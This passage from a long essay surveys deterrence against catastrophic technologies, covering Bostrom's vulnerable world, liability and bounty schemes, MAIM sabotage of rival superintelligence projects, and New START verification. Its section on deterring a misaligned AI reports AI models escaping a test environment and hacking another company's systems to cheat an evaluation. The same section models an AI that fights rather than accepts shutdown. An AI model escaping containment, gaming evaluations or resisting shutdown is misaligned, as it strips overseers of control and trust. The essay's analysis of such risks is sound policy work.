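Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sorts dangerous technologies by how they would lead to disaster. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most inventions so far have been white balls, which are beneficial, or grey ones, which are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that invented it.

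Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing while policing and global governance remain as limited as they are now, at least one invention will almost certainly devastate civilisation. He leaves open whether this is true. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade, which is well below existential catastrophe. He describes four kinds of vulnerability, and deterrent threats work very differently against each.

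#### Easy mass destruction

Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. The energy itself is cheap. Michael Nielsen (2023) calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that electricity equal to a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000.

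The more destructive a weapon is, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilization. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but if the same team could make a germ that killed billions, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

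Some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. He argues that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology, even if all of them were certain to be caught.

Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to devastate civilisation (the "apocalyptic residual") would cut the risk they pose by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require. Suppose there are 10,000 willing attackers, and the number needed could be anywhere from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Deterring half of them would prevent disaster only if the number needed is more than 5,000, which has a chance of about 7.5 per cent.

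Threats may work better on such a group's suppliers and financiers, or on a government that shelters it, because they usually want to go on living. But this works only while attackers need outside help, and the danger in Bostrom's example is that they would no longer need it.

#### Safe first strike

In a second kind of vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, and mutual fear could easily have started a war.

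Deterrence is most useful against nuclear war because the actors are few, identifiable and mostly want to survive. Secure second-strike forces remove much of the incentive to attack first, but some ways of securing them create other dangers. The United States once kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock, which protected them from a surprise attack but raised the risk of accidents. Deterrence also depends on technology continuing to favour retaliation. If a new sensor made every submarine visible, countries that had deterred each other for decades could have a reason to strike first.

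#### Many small harms

Bostrom's third example is a much worse version of global warming, in which greenhouse gases raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C. Drivers and farmers would cause the disaster together, though none of them could cause it alone. He imagines an action that devastates civilisation if half the world takes it, and he thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent of each person's income might be enough to tempt that many people.

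Ordinary penalties can deter emissions. If emitting saves people 1 per cent of their income, a fine of 2 per cent of income that the state collects half the time cancels the gain on average. Military threats are much less suitable, since every country contributes to the harm and a war over emissions could do more damage than the emissions it prevented. Trade penalties are more proportionate, but governments would first have to agree on limits and on who should enforce them.

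#### Unexpected danger

Sometimes nobody knows that an experiment is dangerous. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, with a possible range of 4 to 8. They assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if the Manhattan Project had made a similar mistake when calculating whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

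Deterrence is useless against a danger when the people responsible for it sincerely believe they are safe. Threatening them with death would add nothing, since they already expect to die if they are wrong. Rivalry can even lead people to accept a danger they know about. Bostrom suggests that if the Manhattan Project's calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, its leaders might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

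Laboratory leaks are accidents, but a laboratory's director chooses which viruses to study and how much to spend on safety. Penalties can influence those choices if they apply before a leak happens.

### Deterring a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is meant to serve. Gunitsky doubts that nuclear theory applies much to such a system, because the AI has no territory, population or industrial base that others could threaten, and no voters to answer to. He gives the example of OpenAI models that, in July 2026, broke out of a sealed test environment and compromised the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on an evaluation. He asks how anyone could have deterred them.

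Generous and colleagues write that retaliation could not coerce an uncontrolled AI, and that sanctions, legal liability and even force might stop working once the AI could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. This argument is persuasive for an AI that has already escaped, but less so for one still running on its developer's computers.

People can threaten to switch an AI off. Gunitsky argues that this deters an AI only if it anticipates the punishment and values its own continuity, and he doubts that a system whose copies can run on another server has a survival instinct. But the threat might work without one, because an AI pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being shut down before finishing it. If another copy can finish the task, losing one copy matters little, so the threat has to cover every copy.

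The AI must also expect people to catch it. The threat should be public, but some of the detection methods should stay secret. Generous and colleagues complain that developers train AI on the practices used to detect malicious behaviour, which they compare to giving an adversary one's war plans.

A threat of shutdown can also backfire. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game between human authorities and an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with broadly human-level abilities. The authorities either trust the AGI or shut it down first, and the AGI either cooperates or fights. If the AGI expects to be shut down soon, it has more reason to fight.

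Suppose an AI values continuing to operate under human control at 60, operating free of human control at 100, and being shut down at 0. If it has a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight, fighting is worth 30, so it prefers to cooperate. But if it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to shut it down even if it cooperates, cooperation is worth less than 30, and it fights.

The threat therefore works only if good behaviour keeps the AI running or preserves something else it values. Companies that routinely replace old models would find this hard to promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes how people and AI could each have an incentive to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack could arise here too, between an AI that can copy itself and people who cannot reliably read its intentions.

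People might instead rely on AI's need for the labour and hardware they supply, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) treats as a source of bargaining power. If an AI could not run power stations or make chips without people, killing everyone would eventually destroy it too. The threat would be fully credible because nobody would have to decide to retaliate.

This protection has three weaknesses. It works only if the AI knows that it depends on people and cares what happens after its hardware fails. It lasts only as long as the dependence does, and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate the work that creates that dependence. And an AI that needs human workers could deny them freedom. It could keep enough people alive to maintain its machines and rule the rest forever, which would still be an existential catastrophe.

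Threats are most likely to work on AI systems that people can still monitor, contain and replace, which are also the systems least able to cause an existential catastrophe. Deterring an AI that could survive without human help is a poor substitute for making it safe or not building it.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

The people who build AI are much easier to deter than a misaligned AI system. They choose what to train, they have money and freedom to lose, and their lawyers keep track of new laws. People who run laboratories that study dangerous viruses can be deterred for similar reasons.

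Ordinary liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to take care. But a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a company with $20 billion in assets expects to lose only $20 million, so it has far too little reason to spend on safety. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

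Extinction would leave no victims to sue, no court to hear them and no company to pay. Governments cannot solve this by promising to cover the losses, because they are judgment-proof against existential risks too, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) points out. Nobody could enforce a penalty that depends on extinction, so a penalty has to apply to the risky act, or at least to an accident that people survive.

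The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed using accidents in this way. Courts would award extra damages for harms that are correlated with uninsurable ones. If an AI caused a small disaster that could easily have been a huge one, its developer would also pay for some of the larger risk. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that this might violate constitutional limits on punitive damages, that suitable accidents may be hard to find, and that developers would get only a vague signal about what to do differently.

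The damages needed would also be more than any company could pay. Suppose a company's work is 100 times as likely to cause a certain warning accident as to cause extinction. To reflect the full risk, each such accident should cost the company a hundredth of the harm of extinction. If 8 billion lives are valued at $10 million each, the company would owe $800 trillion per accident, several times the world's annual output. Courts could still encourage caution with much smaller damages, but the company would again be weighing only a small part of the danger.

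Compulsory insurance adds an insurer, which has more money than the company and a reason to monitor it before anything goes wrong. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes rules for AI developers based on those for nuclear power. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence, for harm from events that caused or easily could have caused a catastrophe. The developer alone would be liable, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor their clients, advise them on safety and lobby for stricter rules.

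Insurers can also cover only so much damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that they could feasibly cover all or most of about $20 billion in damages, and calls existential risks uninsurable. It argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should still reduce existential risk if the two have related causes. This seems right for poor security or careless testing. The argument is less reassuring for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, because such an AI might cause no insurance claims before then.

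### Fines and bounties

In *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a way to punish acts directly. Everyone would carry insurance for legal penalties, fines would replace most prison sentences, and bounty hunters would earn money by finding offenders and proving their guilt in court. Insurers would pay the fines, so they would want to prevent offences. A client might, for example, accept close monitoring in return for a lower premium.

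*Bounty Hunter Blackmail* sets the fine at the social harm divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement. For an existential risk, the harm can be the chance of extinction multiplied by its cost. If training an AI model carries a 1 in 100 million chance of killing everyone, the expected harm is $800 million at $10 million per life. If the authorities catch half of all offenders, the fine is $1.6 billion before enforcement costs. An insurer could pay that, and some companies might think the model is worth the fine.

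The fine for work with a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction would be $160 billion. No insurer could cover that, so none would knowingly accept a client that planned such work, and the fine would amount to a ban. But nobody can measure these chances well enough to tell this work from work whose fine an insurer could cover. Counting future generations would also make every fine much larger.

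*fine insured bounties as ai deterrent*, a forum post whose author labels it a "hare-brained scheme", applies Hanson's idea to AI. In its example, Arkansas fines people $1,000 for advancing AI and gives the money to whoever turns them in. Every extra colleague is another possible informer, and someone who buys a lot of AI chips may face a higher insurance premium. The post also points out a loophole, since people who turn themselves in collect their own fines. Making the fine larger than the bounty would close it, but Hanson warns that a large gap between the two can tempt governments to create offences for the revenue.

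Extinction Bounties, a website that promotes a version of the scheme, proposes huge fines for activities such as training a new frontier AI model or trying to create a superbug. Anyone in the world could earn the bounty by providing evidence that leads to a conviction. The site argues that Hanson's system is too strong for everyday offences, where people benefit from some discretion and privacy, and should apply only to a few technologies that could end civilisation. It cites American whistleblower programmes that reward people for reporting fraud as precedents.

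This design avoids having to collect a penalty after extinction, because the offender owes the penalty for training the model, whether or not the model does any harm. It also gives insiders a strong reason to report violations. But lawmakers would have to define the forbidden act in advance, and a definition broad enough to cover every dangerous project would also cover many harmless ones. Hanson admits he has not worked out how far bounty hunters should be allowed to invade people's privacy. Very large rewards could also encourage people to fabricate evidence or, as the forum post suggests, to bring offenders in from places without such a law.

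A tax would avoid some of these problems. Nielsen raises the idea of an "AI danger tax", similar to a carbon tax, which developers could pay as they go without being convicted of anything. It would work better for open, measurable activities than for secret ones, and someone would still have to estimate the danger.

The greatest weakness of these penalties is that they all depend on a government willing to enforce them. Extinction Bounties says that insurance would stop even states from escaping payment, but no insurer can force a government to buy a policy. Given how many people worked for Biopreparat, a large bounty might have brought someone like Pasechnik forward years earlier, but Soviet courts would still not have convicted the organisation. A government that secretly develops dangerous AI today would also have little to fear from its own courts, so only other governments could threaten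 it.

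## Deterring a rival's superintelligence project by threat of sabotage

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's then CEO Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate others through superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt before it succeeds.

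### Why a rival would intervene

Other states would have reason to fear a superintelligence project whether it succeeded or failed. If it succeeded, its owner might develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, warn that such a state might even undermine nuclear deterrence. They write that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. If the developers lost control of the AI, it could threaten everyone, including their own allies.

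Hendrycks and Khoja expect the greatest danger during an "intelligence recursion", when AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming while people were supervising the work least.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one country would get so far ahead. When they wrote in April 2025, China was only about six months behind the United States. They argue that a government that fell further behind might steal its rival's models and could probably protect enough of its nuclear forces to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn even a short lead into a decisive one, and that no state can base its security on the hope that this won't happen.

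There is a problem with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) whether or not superintelligence could defeat a country's second-strike nuclear forces. If it could not, the country could survive coming second and would have less reason to attack its rival's project. If it could, the country would have to act early, while both sides' nuclear forces still worked, and so risk nuclear war to avoid being defenceless later.

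### From espionage to open attack

MAIM's proponents describe a series of increasingly severe measures. A state would begin by spying on the project, then disrupt it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks. After that, it could physically attack data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down, according to *Refining MAIM* (2025), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It also lets the attacker learn whether milder measures are enough. MIRI is an American nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development.

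Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states already have the means to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project. Frontier AI requires billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands would also need little persuading, because they already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it.

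This is why MAIM's proponents present it as the default as well as a plan. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates the prediction that states will sabotage each other's projects from the recommendation that they should make the resulting standoff more stable. The original paper defends both. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same authors, is more cautious and says only that they expect MAIM to become the default as nations recognize the possibility.

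States can already damage one another's data centres, but the threat of sabotage will deter a developer only if the developer believes a rival would carry it out and knows roughly what would provoke the rival.

### How MAIM differs from mutually assured destruction

| | Mutually assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each side threatens | The other's society | The other's AI project, and wider targets as a last resort |
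| When it carries out the threat | After the other attacks | Before the other's project succeeds |
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A judgement that a project has become too dangerous |
| What each side keeps | Its nuclear weapons and its independence | Its existing AI, its independence and a rough balance of power |
| What each side gives up | An effective defence of its people | A bid for AI dominance, and data centres that nobody can attack |
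| How long it is supposed to last | No fixed limit | Some years |

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly deterrence by denial, while mutually assured destruction is deterrence by punishment. A threat of sabotage is in one respect more believable than a threat of nuclear retaliation, because sabotage would benefit the state that carried it out by delaying the project it feared, while nuclear retaliation would bring no such benefit.

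Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including visible attacks, a clear culprit and forces that survive a first strike, and find that MAIM lacks or may lack most of them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that some of these features matter only for retaliation. A developer that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who did it. They are right, but their answer does not cover visibility, because a state has to recognise a dangerous project before it can sabotage it, and such a project is much harder to recognise than a missile launch.

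### Keeping the standoff stable

To make sabotage less likely to cause a war, MAIM's proponents want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspections and other transparency measures would help each side distinguish data centres used in a bid for dominance from those that run ordinary consumer services.

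Under the proposal, states would also avoid hardening their AI projects against attack. This resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, except that the treaty left each country's citizens exposed to attack, while this proposal would leave each government's most valuable computers exposed.

Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a project's security would have to be set precisely, strong enough to keep terrorists and criminals from stealing a model but weak enough for a rival state to observe the project and damage it. A government cannot easily leave a project vulnerable to one foreign intelligence agency while securing it against everyone else.

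Hendrycks and Khoja do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope it will prevent destabilising projects and the conflict they would cause "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence they can verify more reliably. This makes MAIM more defensible, because the risk of war accumulates over time. If the standoff carried a 2 per cent chance of a major war each year, the total risk would be about 10 per cent over five years and 64 per cent over fifty.

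Over centuries, MAIM could reduce existential risk only through whatever arrangement replaced it. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence an organic path to cooperation, because states would want to see into one another's projects and would be reluctant to accept a halt that nobody could enforce. That is plausible, but a threatened state could also hide its work. The nuclear standoff shows how a temporary arrangement can become permanent once governments organise their forces around it.

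### Seeing what a rival is building

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments would often misjudge a rival's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but progress also depends on algorithms and on how efficiently a model learns from data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than leading American models. The company attributed this partly to better algorithms, and senior American officials said they had not anticipated the model.

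Many laboratories would be working at once, and one might have a breakthrough before foreign analysts understood what had happened. Each government would also have a reason to make its projects look less advanced than they were. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because an agent with enough access to judge a rival's progress could also steal the methods behind it.

A government that misses a rival's bid for dominance may lose its independence, but if it mistakes a cloud-computing project for such a bid, it may start a needless conflict. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and intelligence agencies detect 90 per cent of these but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the others. They would raise 67 alarms, of which 49 would be false.

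Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side strikes early because it expects the other to do so. This is the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling studied, applied to data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that inspections would reduce mistakes, and that there would be time to respond because most projections have AI taking months or years to improve itself to superintelligence. They are right that governments would fear one another even without MAIM. But MAIM makes sabotage the expected response to an alarm, so each false alarm could do more damage unless the inspections came first.

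### Where to draw the line

Governments would also need some shared idea of what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney warn of "salami slicing", in which a developer advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response. A nuclear strike is a single event, but AI systems can take over research from people gradually.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its own successors without human involvement. They think this would clearly justify disruption. They also argue that a threat need not be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws also constrain people despite using vague words such as "reasonable".

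The legal comparison is weak because courts decide what "reasonable" means, and no court could settle a dispute between Washington and Beijing in time. The comparison with cyberattacks is stronger, but a power grid failure would be obvious to everyone, while outsiders might not notice that an AI company had stopped relying on its human researchers.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if talks failed to clarify the limits, the first acts of sabotage would signal that a developer had gone too far. This conflicts with their claim that MAIM does not depend on knowing who was responsible. A developer that cannot tell sabotage from an equipment failure, or Chinese sabotage from Russian, learns little about which government objects or what would satisfy it. Secrecy makes sabotage less provocative than an open attack, but also makes it a poor way to send a message.

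MIRI objects that a recursion is about the last moment when anyone could respond. Even developers find it hard to predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can add abilities to a model after its main training. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which are easier to monitor. An earlier line would also lengthen breakout time, the time a violator needs to get from detectable cheating to a decisive capability, but it would delay many of AI's benefits.

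MIRI also finds the plan for transparency circular, because states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja answer only part of this. They expect states to start with espionage and add verification later, and they accept that transparency could support earlier red lines if one drawn at a recursion proved too late. The two sides therefore disagree less than the dispute suggests, and a government that doubts its spies would be safer with an earlier red line.

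### Whether sabotage would deter or only delay

A developer may decide that a project is worth the risk of sabotage. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this problem in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it, so the threat gives it little reason to stop.

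Suppose superintelligence is worth 50 times what the project costs, and sabotage destroys the project but does no other harm. The expected net value of going ahead, as a multiple of the project's cost, is (1 − *s*) × 50 − 1, where *s* is the chance that sabotage succeeds. This stays positive until *s* reaches 98 per cent. If the attacker also inflicts harm worth 50 whenever the sabotage succeeds, the threshold falls to 49 per cent. To deter a determined developer, a state would therefore need either near-perfect sabotage or a threat that extends well beyond the AI project. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and warns that the wider threat would be much more likely to lead to uncontrolled escalation.

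The evidence for near-perfect sabotage is poor. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier version of a model, repair buildings and move work elsewhere. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. MIRI reports that this slowed both sides but was never seen to stop AI development, even when players used unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes. MIRI acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game may be more willing to continue than a government whose data centres have been attacked.

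Sabotage may also become less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that better algorithms and chips would keep reducing the computing power needed for a dangerous system. Developers could eventually train one across many small sites, so attacks on large data centres would slow progress but not halt it permanently. They conclude that deterrence is likely to be temporary, even if states want to keep it.

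Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a project. A developer would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it hardened its project and refused to negotiate, other states would know what it intended. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, adds that states could agree to keep their computing power centralised so that it remained vulnerable to sabotage.

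All of this could be valuable, but it is a more modest aim than deterrence. A standoff that doubles the length of a race gives people more time to prepare, but if it slows both rivals equally, each remains as afraid of losing as before.

### Whether sabotage would start the war it was meant to prevent

States have attacked rivals' weapons programmes before. Barnett and Scher mention Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran. But none of these targets could have retaliated with a large nuclear attack on the United States, as China or Russia could.

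A country might be too afraid of retaliation to carry out its threat of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the uncertain, more distant risk of American dominance to the immediate risk of nuclear war. The United States could increase their fear by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, while hardening and hiding those projects. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

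The methods of sabotage could also become more dangerous over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect leading projects to use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state that still wanted to stop its rival would have only missiles left. A leader who misunderstood the arrangement, or did not share its assumptions, could cause a crisis even if most officials on both sides understood it.

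Rehman and his colleagues describe threats of sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja call them self-defence against a bid for total power, and say that the race itself creates the danger of war. Russia, for example, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that a gradual and predictable escalation ladder would give leaders a less drastic option.

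The risk of war depends less on whether sabotage counts as self-defence than on how the country under attack would see it. A government that regards its AI industry as the basis of its economy and armed forces is unlikely to treat an attack on that industry as a limited measure. The escalation ladder probably makes war less likely than a sudden unexplained strike would, but more likely than a race in which nobody intends to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that such a race is not a realistic possibility, and much of the disagreement is about whether they are right.

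### Why fear of catastrophe may not restrain the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) uses a formal model to argue that, without any threat, governments might not slow down however large the catastrophe, even though a misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone.

In a simplified example, two states are about to deploy a dangerous AI. The first to deploy gains *V* if the AI stays under control, and the other gains nothing. With probability *r*, the AI causes a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. Deploying first is worth (1 − *r*)*V* − *rD*, while waiting as the rival deploys is worth −*rD*, because the catastrophe harms both. The difference is (1 − *r*)*V*, so *D* does not affect the choice. If *r* is 10 per cent and *V* is 50, a *D* above 450 makes even the winner worse off on average than if neither state deployed, but each state still prefers to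 go first.

Tan calls this combination of conditions the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the potential catastrophe gets worse. Mutually assured destruction avoids this problem because a government that does not attack can usually expect to survive. In a race to superintelligence, a government that holds back may suffer the catastrophe anyway.

This result assumes that the rival will go ahead whatever happens. If there is a chance *x* that stopping one project also stops the other, restraint is better when *xrD* exceeds (1 − *r*)*V*. With *D* at 1,000 and the other figures as before, restraint is better when *x* is above 45 per cent. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Their model covers the choice before a race begins, rather than a race already under way as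 in Tan's. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate a similar choice with numbers. In their example, each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is never worse and is better if the rival races, so even a slight suspicion that the rival will race would favour it. They argue separately that one state's restraint makes the other less likely to race, which would help if each could see the other holding back.

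The best argument for MAIM comes from these models, although MAIM's proponents do not put it this way. A state that could reliably sabotage its rival could stop its own project without leaving the prize to someone else. Sabotage raises *x*, and it also imposes a loss only on the state that races, so the loss does not cancel out. Tan suggests two other ways to change the incentives, making developers liable for the danger they create and sharing the winner's gains. But the liability in Tan's model would have to reach twice the loss each side would suffer in the catastrophe, far more than the cost of a wrecked data centre.

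### Misalignment and the value of delay

Sabotage does not make AI systems safer. Barnett and Scher, who also work at MIRI, warn that even if the United States and China could convince each other that neither sought dominance, they might rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
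| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| American national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt and assumed that governments could achieve one. Still, the ratings show the main trade-off in MAIM, which lowers the risk of losing control of AI but carries a high risk of war.

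Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that MAIM targets one of the most likely ways to lose control of AI, since it threatens any state that lets AI design its own successors. Delay would also give researchers more time to work on alignment. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states in a standoff may train AI systems to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power. They leave open whether deterrence would increase or reduce the danger from misalignment overall.

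If the only goal is to reduce existential risk, a modest improvement in safety could justify a considerable risk of war. In a hypothetical example, the standoff raises the chance of nuclear war by 10 percentage points, and one such war in 100 leads to an existential catastrophe, which adds 0.1 points of existential risk. If the delay reduces the chance that superintelligence permanently disempowers humanity from 10 to 9 per cent, it removes ten times as much risk as the standoff adds. But the standoff also adds a one-in-ten chance of a war that could kill hundreds of millions of people, and nobody knows whether the delay would achieve even that 1-point reduction. If researchers made no progress on alignment during the delay, the standoff would have increased the risk of war without making superintelligence safer.

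MAIM might also stop one government from using superintelligence to impose a permanent tyranny. Delaney notes that people disagree about how good a future shared between the United States and China would be compared with one dominated by the United States. A balance of power would at least keep more than one future possible.

### Whether governments have adopted it

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as official policy. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in April 2025 that nations did not yet operate under its principles, and American policy soon moved in a different direction. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win". Governments may be secretly preparing to disrupt foreign AI projects, but preparations that rivals don't know about would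 not deter them.

In December 2025 Delaney estimated a roughly 25 per cent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, would slow AI development by at least six months. He assumed that the United States would lead the race and multiplied his estimates of three probabilities. These were a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. None of these numbers is based on a record of similar events, and the second and third depend on each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. The estimate does show that a scenario can be unlikely even if each step seems more likely than not.

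Some RAND analysts would reduce the fear of coming second in the race to superintelligence instead of threatening the leader. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry and seek to deter conflict over AI by increasing resilience.

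Resilience lowers the loss a government expects from holding back (*L* in the earlier algebra), which makes a desperate attack less likely. It also would not give governments a reason to leave their data centres exposed. But a country that could survive a rival's temporary lead might still not survive a superintelligence that nobody controlled, so resilience would have to come with limits on what either side builds.

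## How rival states can check each other's restraint

Two governments that fear each other will limit their weapons or AI projects only if each can verify that the other is keeping to the limits. Verification can work even between governments that distrust each other completely, because neither has to believe the other's promises. It can also serve as deterrence by denial, since a government gains nothing by cheating if its rival notices and reacts in time.

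### The five steps of verification

Verification begins when a country declares what it has. Its rival observes what it can, compares this with the declaration and challenges anything that doesn't match. If the answer is unconvincing, the rival responds, for example by leaving the agreement or building more weapons of its own.

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, covered all five steps. It took effect on 5 February 2011. According to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers in total. Strategic weapons are long-range weapons that can reach the other country's homeland. The limit on total launchers kept either side from holding hundreds of spares for a quick build-up.

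Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia each declared the location, number and technical characteristics of their weapons in a database (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2018). They updated it every six months (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *New START Fact Sheet*, 2017) and notified each other of changes in between. For example, the United States sent a notice whenever a heavy bomber left the country for more than 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New START* reports 1,800 notices in the first year.

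Each side also watched the other with satellites, and the treaty forbade either side to obstruct them. They exchanged telemetry, the measurements a missile transmits in flight, from up to five launches a year. Each could make 18 on-site inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones.

Inspectors checked the declarations by arriving at a missile base at short notice, choosing one missile and counting its warheads. If Russia had declared four warheads on that missile and the inspectors found five, they had caught a violation. The base commander could not know which missile they would choose, so an extra warhead on any of them might be found. Edward Warner, who represented the US defense secretary in the negotiations, told senators that this would deter cheating because each side knew how well the other could uncover discrepancies,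 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

Either country could take a complaint to a joint commission, which had to meet at least twice a year. But no court could impose a penalty, so a country that remained dissatisfied could only withhold its own cooperation, withdraw or build more weapons.

### How New START ended

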